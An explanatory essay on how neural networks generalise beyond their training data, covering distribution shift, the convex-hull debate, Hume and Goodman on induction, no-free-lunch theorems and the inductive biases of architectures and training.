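# How neural networks generalise beyond their training experience, and whether larger networks do it better

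## What counts as generalising beyond training experience?

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a system's ability to give correct answers on cases that were not among the examples it learned from. A spam filter trained on a million labelled messages, for example, is useful only if it also sorts new messages correctly. Neural networks, the learning systems behind current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, usually generalise well when new cases resemble the training examples and often fail when they do not. Researchers disagree about how much increasing a network's size reduces these failures. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because "beyond the training data" has several meanings and a network can succeed under one while failing under another.

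### Networks, training and the held-out test

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog". Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation to the sums and passes the results on. The multipliers make up most of the network's parameters, and training is the search for good parameter values.

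The search needs a measure of error, called the loss. Cho (2025), in the university lecture notes *Machine Learning*, points out that the obvious measure, the number of mistakes, is almost useless for guiding the search. A tiny change in a parameter hardly ever turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to move. Practitioners therefore use a smooth substitute, and the most common is cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

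Gradient descent then lowers the loss. *Learning Without Training* (2026) describes it as starting from an initial guess at the parameters, computing the slope of the loss with respect to them, and moving them a step in the opposite direction. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. For example, suppose a network with one parameter, w, predicts y as w times x, and is trained with squared error on a single example, x = 2 and y = 6. At w = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. A step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3. Large networks follow the same procedure with billions of parameters.

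The finished rule also gives an output for x = 1,000, where there was no example, because it has the form "w times x". A rule with another form could have fitted the same example and given a different output at 1,000. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one generalisation rather than others that fit the examples equally well.

To check whether a network has done more than memorise its training data, practitioners test it on data held back from training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that this test set is reliable only while it is fresh, because if someone tries many models on it and picks the best, that model's score will be partly due to luck. For a fresh test set, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most the test error plus √(ln(2/δ)/2m), where m is the number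 of test cases. For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.014, so a network that errs on 5 per cent of those cases has, with 95 per cent confidence, a true error of at most 6.4 per cent. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

"True error" here means error over the training distribution, which is the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from that same population, and it implies nothing about any other. In a made-up example from an introductory Princeton text, a model predicts body weight from height, exercise and calories. The data come from 200 random residents of the town, with 160 used for training and 40 for testing. A good score on those 40 supports predictions about other residents but not about sumo wrestlers in Osaka, and testing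 another 10,000 people in Princeton would not change that.

Test cases from a different population than the training examples are out-of-distribution, and any difference between the training distribution and the cases met in use is a distribution shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces many failed deployments to developers who never asked where their data came from or what they would do with the model's outputs. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models' accuracies on one image collection do not carry over to another, even a similar one, but their ranking mostly does. This pattern is empirical, with no theorem behind it, and a hospital that knows which of two models is better still doesn't know whether either is good enough to use.

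### Five kinds of departure

Cases can differ from the training examples in at least five ways.

- The frequencies of familiar cases change: a network that learned from X-rays in which one patient in twenty had a rare disease moves to a clinic where half the patients have it.
- Inputs lie outside the range seen: a network that learned house prices from homes of 50 to 200 square metres gets a mansion of 900.
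- Familiar parts come in new combinations: a network that has had red squares and blue circles in training gets a blue square. Correct handling of such cases is compositional generalisation.
- The problem is longer: a network that learned to add five-digit numbers gets two numbers of twenty digits. Success here is length generalisation.
- The task itself is new: a network that learned to translate and summarise gets the rules of a board game that somebody invented this morning.

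A change in how often each kind of case appears can greatly increase a network's error rate, even when every case is familiar. Suppose the X-ray network errs on 5 per cent of ordinary patients and 40 per cent of patients with the rare disease. If one patient in twenty has the disease, the overall error rate is 6.75 per cent. If one in two has it, the same network, with the same parameters, has an error rate of 22.5 per cent.

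The difference between a new combination and a new part is easiest to see in artificial tasks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters that a language model must transform by fixed rules. If training contained the string A P P L, then A P P L is a familiar test, P A L P is a new arrangement of the same letters, and A P P Y contains a letter that the training string lacked. In other tasks, these kinds of novelty overlap. A sum longer than any in training can combine familiar digits in a new way and also fall outside the range of the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, describe a clinician asking about a new drug in a new group of patients, where the facts, the population and the format of the task may all be unfamiliar.

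There is also no agreed list of types of generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, distinguishes six types. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) lists another six in order of increasing abstraction, from new samples to new "scopes".

Distinguishing the kinds of generalisation still matters in practice, because doing well on one unfamiliar test does not show that a network will do well on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) further trained language models from the OLMo2 and OPT families on a task and tested them on several out-of-distribution test sets during that training. After subtracting what performance on familiar data already predicted, they found no general pattern in whether a model that improved on one set also improved on the others. Scores on two test sets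 could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another.

### Inside and outside the data

Geometry seems to offer a more general definition that covers all five kinds. An input of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. If the training examples were dots on a sheet of paper, a rubber band stretched around them would enclose their convex hull. In any number of dimensions, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A network interpolates when it makes a prediction for a point in the hull, and extrapolates when the point is outside it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls it a "folk-theory" that neural networks are good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation.

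Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue against this view by showing that new cases almost never fall inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the intuition, which is that in many dimensions almost all of a body's volume lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner ball with 95 per cent of the radius holds only 0.95^100 of the volume, or about 0.6 per cent. New points therefore land near the surface, where the training points hardly ever surround them.

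Balestriero and colleagues consider points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. They show that as d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N training points goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. At d = 100, far fewer dimensions than a thumbnail photograph has, this threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion training points.

The true requirement is much higher. The chance that a new point, drawn uniformly from the body, lands in the hull equals the share of the body's volume that the hull fills. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports the known results on that share. A ball needs roughly d^(d/2) points, or about 10^100 at d = 100. A cube needs about 2.14^d, or about 10^33 at the same dimension. In the ball, a sample size near 2^(d/2) is where at least one sampled point first tends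 to fall inside the hull of the others, and the hull still fills almost none of the ball at that size. The published threshold is therefore wrong as a condition for interpolation, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues draw from it.

Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger ones). They examined the raw pixels and the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from each image shortly before classifying it. When they used 10 of those 512 numbers, chosen at random, 90 to 95 per cent of the test images fell in the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share was 14 per cent for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. These networks classify test images well despite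 extrapolating, so membership of the hull is no guide to whether a network will succeed.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. The same test case can be an interpolation in one space and an extrapolation in another. His simplest example has two artificial neurons that respond to positions along a line, each most strongly at a different position. On the line, a test position between two training positions lies inside their hull. Plotting the same three positions by the responses of the two neurons puts them on a curve. The hull of the two training cases is then the straight segment between them, and the test case lies off that segment.

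He then looked for the better description in trained networks. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the activity of 128 neurons into a few numbers and reconstructed it from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy, and the great majority of test images lay in the training hull there. The share of images in the hull showed no obvious relation to accuracy, but the network classified a test image correctly more often the nearer it was to a training example. The networks were small and the images easy, so these figures may not carry over to current systems. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* finds that both accounts are probably right, with most predictions outside the hull in the raw space but close to the data along the curved surface on which the data lie.

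If so, the dispute is over which space to measure in, and geometry cannot settle that. Bonnasse-Gahot's small space was derived from the trained network. Using it to decide what counts as near lets the network define similarity, which doesn't help someone who wants to know beforehand whether the network will cope with a new case. Measuring distance in pixels is independent of the network but nearly useless, since a photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels can be further from the original than a picture of something else. We therefore need some other standard of similarity to say that an input is "outside the training data". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this difficulty about neural networks when he asked what makes two inputs count as the same type.

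### Language models and their unknown training data

Even the training distribution is hard to state for language models, the neural networks that now attract most attention. A language model predicts text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it, with cross-entropy as the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains further on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

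After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt defines three invented words and gives a sentence that uses them, the model may translate the sentence. This makes it harder to say whether a task is new, because the training data may contain none of these words but thousands of texts that define terms and then use them.

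People also use "bigger" for several quantities that can vary separately. Model scale is the number of parameters, and data is the amount of text or other examples used in training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it rises with both. Test-time compute is the computation the trained model uses to answer a question. Test-time reasoning is extra test-time compute, usually used to write out intermediate steps before the answer. The same network can answer immediately or after pages of working, so a gain from longer working is not evidence about the effect of adding parameters.

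Each stage of training has its own data, so Wang and colleagues propose calling an input out-of-distribution relative to a stage when it is sufficiently improbable under that stage's distribution. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining text but unlike the fine-tuning examples. If the model fails on such a request, it has failed to follow an instruction, which needs a different remedy from missing knowledge. The distinction is useful, but the definition sets no threshold, and almost any particular paragraph is improbable under any distribution over text. Identifying an unusual kind of paragraph requires grouping texts into kinds, which again requires deciding which texts are similar.

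Applying the definition also requires knowing the training distribution. Wang and colleagues note that many developers disclose their pretraining text only in part or not at all. An outsider who writes a puzzle that a model then solves cannot rule out that the puzzle, or a similar one, was in the training text. Even when the text is public, there is too much of it to read, and a search for exact copies will miss paraphrases and translations.

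Researchers have two main ways around this. One is to control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that another language model wrote and that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. The model reads single letters, so a typo cannot change how the text divides into tokens, and the experimenters put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of words. They therefore know what is unfamiliar and can set how much of it there is, but only for a toy model. The other way is to test large commercial models on material that their training text probably held little of. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does this with esoteric programming languages, and uses mainstream languages as the familiar comparison. However, the training text may still have held some of this material, and a model that has learned Python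 well has also learned a great deal that applies to an obscure language.

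## Why can examples alone not settle how to generalise?

The one-parameter network described earlier produced an answer for x = 1,000 only because its designer chose the form "w times x" before training. More examples would not have removed the need for that choice, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Swoyer (2003), in *Supplement to Relativism*, notes that the same problem arises in every inference from samples, whether in a child learning a first language or in microphysics. A learner therefore needs something besides its examples. Philosophers reached this conclusion long before anyone built a learning machine, and computer scientists later stated it precisely.

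### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why people who have always been nourished by bread expect the next loaf to nourish them too. He considered two kinds of reasoning that might justify the expectation. Demonstration, as in geometry, establishes only claims whose denial is a contradiction, and the course of nature could change without contradiction. Anyone can conceive of snow that tastes of salt, or of trees that flourish in December. Reasoning from experience is circular, because past cases are evidence about future ones only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past. Hume did not advise anyone to stop expecting bread to nourish them, but he attributed the expectation to habit rather than to any argument.

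The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls the missing premise the Uniformity Principle, the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Critics have long complained that it is too vague to use, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. Having been under 40 on every birthday so far gives a person no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next. Hume himself observed that eggs look alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

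Nelson Goodman made this vagueness a problem of its own in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, lectures he gave in London in 1953. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports the conclusions that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. But the first conclusion implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Goodman objected to Hume's account because regularities "are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere", so a theory of prediction has to specify which ones to extend.

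Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many more successful predictions than "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the same evidence, the one with the better entrenched terms overrides the other. Whether a prediction is valid then depends on how people have described the world in the past. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that this solution is inadequate. The theory explains which predictions people accept but gives no reason to think they will come true. It also offers little to a network that starts from random parameters, because the network has no record of past predictions. A language model may acquire something like entrenchment from its training text, in which people often write "green" and almost never write "grue", but then the preference comes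 from the writers' habits.

### Three bits and eight rules

Tom Mitchell's 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, brought the argument into machine learning. Mitchell considered a learner with no bias, which keeps every rule that fits its examples and rejects the rest. He showed that such a learner can only repeat the labels it received for those examples. The definition of inductive bias given earlier matches Mitchell's, which Gordon and desJardins quote in a 1995 survey.

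A small case proves that examples alone cannot settle how to generalise. The inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each. The learner receives five labelled examples: 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, while 100 and 101 have the label 1. The remaining inputs, 011, 110 and 111, could each have either label, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit all five examples.

Most people would guess that the label equals the first bit, which gives 0, 1 and 1 for the remaining inputs. Another learner could match the five known labels but predict the opposite, 1, 0 and 0, for the others. The table shows how many answers each learner gets right under each of the eight rules.

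| True labels of 011, 110, 111 | Correct when copying the first bit | Correct when predicting the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Any other learner would also total 12, because four of the eight rules label each remaining input 0 and the other four label it 1, so any prediction is right under exactly half of them. The same proof works for any number of remaining inputs. If 999,000 of a million possible inputs are labelled, a learner's accuracy on the last thousand, averaged over all the rules that fit the labels, is still one half.

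David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result, which became known as a no-free-lunch theorem. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, it applies when the labels contain no noise and error is the share of wrong answers on inputs outside the training set. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all learners then have the same expected error, which is one half when there are two possible labels. Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, the standard practice of setting aside part of the training data, testing several learning methods on it and choosing the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the method with the most errors, yet it does just as well when averaged over all possible rules.

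The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that the theorem shows only that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. This is weaker than the claim people often cite it for, that no method can be better than another in general. All methods perform equally well when averaged over all rules, but nearly all of those rules look like coin tosses, and one method can easily beat another on every problem that people actually meet.

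### What a restriction buys

Suppose the three-bit learner assumes that the true rule is a conjunction, meaning that it gives the label 1 exactly when certain bits have certain values. Only two conjunctions fit the five examples: "the first bit is 1" and "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0". Both give 011 the label 0, so the learner can now deduce that label. They disagree about 110 and 111, but seeing the label of either one would settle the other. In his later textbook, Mitchell formally defined inductive bias as the smallest set of assumptions that, together with the examples, makes the learner's predictions follow deductively. A learner that also prefers the shorter of two fitting conjunctions will choose "the first bit is 1" without another example, because its bias includes a preference for shorter rules as well as a restriction to conjunctions.

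How much a restriction saves depends on the size of the hypothesis space, H, the set of rules that the learner is able to end up with. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from the training distribution, and call a rule bad if its true error there exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a randomly drawn case right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

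m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits all of them has a true error of at most ε.

Ten-bit inputs can take 1,024 values, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 710, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 7,128 examples, seven times the number of inputs. This bound is cautious, but the number needed is still large. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner that memorises labels and guesses elsewhere needs about 1,650 random draws to bring its average error down to 10 per cent. By then it has seen four-fifths of all the inputs, so it has hardly generalised. If only conjunctions are allowed, there are 3^10 = 59,049 rules, because each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter. The formula then gives 140 examples, which leave at least 884 inputs unseen.

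This seems to contradict Wolpert, who states that a low training error, an inflexible learner and a large sample, even together, do not make a low error on unseen inputs probable. Part of the explanation is that the bound also counts inputs the learner has already seen, but the larger part is what the probabilities refer to. If somebody labels 140 different ten-bit inputs by tossing a coin, the probability that some conjunction fits them all is at most 59,049/2^140, or about 4 in 10^38. Anyone who finds one will therefore conclude that the labels did not come from coin tosses. But someone who is certain that all 2^1024 rules are equally likely cannot conclude this, and must attribute the fit to luck and expect to be wrong on half of the remaining inputs. The bound and the theorem are both correct, and people who trust a good fit are relying on an assumption that Wolpert's average excludes.

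A restriction can also rule out the right concept. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a learner with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn a concept which that language cannot describe. For instance, no conjunction expresses "exactly one of the first two bits is 1". If all inputs are equally likely, the best conjunction is wrong on a quarter of them, however many examples the learner receives.

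Even a correct restriction guarantees low error only on the training distribution. Suppose the ten bits record a patient's symptoms and the diagnosis depends on fever alone. In the clinic that supplied the data, every patient with a fever also has a cough, and nobody else does. "Fever" and "cough" are both conjunctions, and both have zero error in that clinic. Even a hundred million more patients from there would not show which rule is correct. At a second clinic, half the patients have a fever, half have a cough and the two are unrelated, so the cough rule misdiagnoses half the patients.

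Milder shifts raise the error less. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as frequent as it was in training, the error rises to at most k times its old value. When k is 3, for example, a guarantee of at most 10 per cent error becomes a guarantee of at most 30 per cent. No such k exists for the two clinics, because fever without a cough never occurred at the first one.

### Weighting rules by simplicity

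The no-free-lunch average treats a rule that copies the first bit and a rule with no pattern as equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that this assumption does not describe the world. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program, in a fixed language, that prints a string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. But there are few short programs, so most strings have none. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string. A uniform draw over all possible labellings therefore almost always picks one that nobody could compress or learn from.

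Ray Solomonoff proposed an alternative to the uniform draw in 1964. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has K bits, his universal prior gives that hypothesis a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The prior rules out no hypothesis that a program can express, which avoids the problem that Utgoff and Mitchell described. Nobody can run the method exactly, because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, in general.

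A preference of this kind also guarantees a limit on a rule's true error. In the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, P(h) is the weight given to a rule h before training and n is the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every rule is at most its training error plus √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule that takes 100 bits to describe has a true error at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible rules, so it can hold even when there are infinitely many.

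To test whether real data have this kind of simplicity, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress labels. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, or about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, compared with 3.3 bits for a label with ten equally likely values. Even with the compressed network and the decoding program included, the total was well below the size of the labels stored directly, for the CIFAR photographs and for most of the tables they tried. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much. They also arranged tables, on subjects such as flight delays, as images and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well although the tables had no spatial structure, which suggests that very different subjects share some structure and that networks themselves tend to learn simple rules.

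These results are good evidence that the datasets people study don't come from a uniform draw. They don't answer Hume, because they only show that data have been compressible so far. The datasets are also a biased sample, since people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what is left a partial justification, because theorems can guarantee how well a learner does relative to its model or prior, but the choice of model or prior remains an assumption. For example, the bound with P(h) holds for any weights fixed before seeing the data, including weights that favour grue. Its guarantee is useful only if some heavily weighted rule also fits the data, which depends on the world.

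Simplicity also depends on the language of description. In English "green" is a basic word, and "grue" needs a clause about time t. Suppose another language has basic words for "grue" and for "bleen", which means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise". If the extra clause adds 20 bits to the description, a learner that uses English starts with odds of about a million to one for green, and a learner that uses the other language starts with the same odds for grue. Observations before t don't change either learner's odds, because both hypotheses predict them perfectly.

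Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. A program in one general-purpose language runs in another if one adds a translator, whose length does not grow with the data. In the example, the first green emerald after t refutes grue, and the second learner recovers after one mistake. This reply is sound for a learner that keeps receiving corrections over a long run of data. It helps much less with a network whose parameters stay fixed after training, because the mistakes come when circumstances change and the network can no longer learn from them.

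Even if everyone agrees on the language, the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the one people want. Suppose that doctors diagnose a disease when a patient has a fever, a rash and a stiff neck, and that nurses in the clinic that supplies the training examples give exactly those patients a red wristband. "Red wristband" is a shorter rule than the three symptoms together, and it fits every example. A learner that prefers simplicity will choose it and will fail in any hospital without wristbands. To prevent this, somebody must supply patients for whom the two rules give different diagnoses, or give the learner a more specific bias than simplicity. Whether that amounts to telling the learner in advance what is relevant is a separate philosophical question.

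Some learners that favour simple rules cannot use all of them. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. Many short algorithms that would generalise well need more than this, so transformers cannot run them.

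## What makes neural networks prefer some generalisations to others?

The bounds in the previous section guarantee low error for a learner that has few rules to choose from, or that gives most of its weight to a few. Large neural networks have an enormous number to choose from, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of the CIFAR photographs, and replaced each of its 50,000 training labels with one drawn at random. Then they trained standard networks on the relabelled images without changing any settings.

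One of these networks, a small version of the image-recognition design Inception, has about 1.65 million parameters. It learned all 50,000 random labels but classified only 9.8 per cent of new images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same design also got every training image right, but it classified 86 per cent of new images correctly. Learning the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

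Regularisation is any addition to training that discourages complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large parameters. The small network reached 86 per cent without it and 89 per cent with it, so most of the network's success must come from something else.

The number of parameters cannot explain the difference, because the network that generalised and the network that memorised have the same number. It also does little to limit which functions a network can represent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. The network uses d parameters to project the examples onto a line at different positions. The other 2n parameters, one threshold and one weight per example, define a jagged line through all n labels. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so 103,072 parameters are enough, about a sixteenth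 as many as the small Inception network has.

If a network can give the training images any of the 10^50,000 possible labellings, ln|H| is at least 115,000. The bound for an error of 10 per cent then requires more than 1.15 million examples, 23 times as many as the collection contains. The network's success must therefore come from a preference for some of the rules that fit the training images over others.

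### What the design builds in

Part of this preference comes from a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks of similar size on CIFAR-10 without regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on random training labels | Accuracy on new images after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
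| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

All four networks can memorise almost anything, yet their accuracy on new images differs by up to 35 percentage points. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, unlike the perceptrons. In a perceptron, each neuron in the first layer has its own weight for each of the 3,072 pixel values, so a layer of 1,024 neurons, one for each position in the image, has 3.1 million weights. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of the image and all the neurons share the same weights, so with patches of, for example, 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, the whole layer needs 27 weights.

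Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. If a cat moves to the left of the picture, a convolutional layer's responses move left with it, a property called translation equivariance. A perceptron has neither assumption built in, so it would learn just as well if somebody scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, even though a person could no longer recognise the photographs. Convolution builds in no assumption about rotation, so it doesn't help a network recognise an upside-down cat.

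Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about their input. Their central operation, attention, computes for each part of the input a weighted average of information from the other parts. According to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), this operation is equivariant over permutations, which means that reordering the parts only reorders the outputs. Designers therefore add a code for position to each part, and the network has to learn from data which positions are neighbours.

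A neural network can learn a symmetry very well without having it built in. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that image transformers can be more translation-equivariant after training than convolutional networks, in which sampling effects between layers spoil the exact symmetry. He also describes networks that prefer a symmetry without enforcing it. For molecules, whose properties stay the same when they rotate, a preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as strict enforcement after training on very little data. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, the preference worked much better than strict enforcement.

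### The pull towards simple functions

Training narrows the choice further, because gradient descent first fits the low frequencies of a function, the parts that rise and fall slowly as the input changes. Researchers call this spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which networks learned sums of sine waves. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

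Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove why this happens in networks with far more parameters than examples. The remaining error splits into components, and the simpler ones shrink faster. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that the time needed to learn a component grows with the square of its frequency. If the error in a wave of frequency 1 halves every 100 steps, the error in a wave of frequency 10 halves every 10,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, the first error is down to about a thousandth of its original size, while the second is still at 93 per cent.

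If a slowly varying function fits the labels, training removes nearly all the error before the network has added much of the rapidly varying components. A slowly varying function can't fit random labels, because two almost identical photographs of cats may have different labels, and the function then has to change abruptly between them.

A smoother function is not always better, though. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured the bias in image classifiers and found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall but lower them near the examples of each class. Presumably a good classifier varies little within a class and sharply between classes.

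A preference for simple functions can also arise without gradient descent. Many parameter settings produce the same function, and *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that simple functions have far more settings than complex ones. Parameters chosen at random would therefore produce a simple function more often.

A single neuron with two inputs, each +1 or −1, can show the effect. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible rules for two such inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, each of the six rules that ignore at least one input, such as "always 1" or "copy x₁", comes up 10.8 per cent of the time. Each of the eight rules that single out one combination, such as "1 only if both inputs are +1", comes up 4.4 per cent of the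 time. The other two rules, "the inputs differ" and "the inputs match", never come up because no setting of the three parameters produces them, though a larger network can produce them.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) examine how strong such a bias has to be in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The number of functions that take K bits to describe roughly doubles with each extra bit. Without a bias, complex functions would therefore be far more probable in total than simple ones, but a bias that halves a function's probability with each extra bit cancels this growth. They find a bias of this kind in networks that classify strings of bits. By combining it with how well each function fits the data, they could accurately predict which functions gradient descent would reach.

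Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent itself contributes to generalisation. Wilson cites experiments that drew parameters at random until a draw fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones. This is feasible only on small problems, because each additional label makes a successful draw less likely. But it shows that a network can generalise without being trained by gradient descent. The two accounts may describe the same fact, since *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* finds that the parameters that produce fast waves occupy a small volume of all possible settings.

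### Preferences from earlier training

Pretraining gives a network preferences that its designers did not build into the architecture. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman, 2018) describes networks that develop a shape bias while learning to recognise objects. Children have the same bias, so they apply a new word such as "fork" to things of the same shape rather than the same colour.

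McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a bias they had chosen. They started with a probabilistic model that builds artificial languages from simple operations, such as joining or repeating strings, and makes languages with short definitions more probable. They sampled many languages from this model. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings, had it predict others, and used its mistakes to adjust the original network's starting parameters. They wanted these parameters to let the network learn any such language quickly.

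The network learned from nearly as few examples as an earlier Bayesian program when tested on 56 languages new to it. An identical network without this preparation needed about ten times as many examples as the program did. The prepared network could also learn from 8.5 million words spoken by parents to children, far more text than the Bayesian program could process.

It is less clear that the network acquired the intended preference. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested one of the published networks on the language AⁿBⁿ, a run of A's followed by an equally long run of B's. After 1,000 training strings, none with more than 16 A's, the network had a perfect score on the measure McCoy and Griffiths used, which compares only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could not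 correctly predict where strings with more than 38 A's end, and 100,000 training strings raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule for every length. When Well and colleagues trained the network longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, its predictions on new strings became worse.

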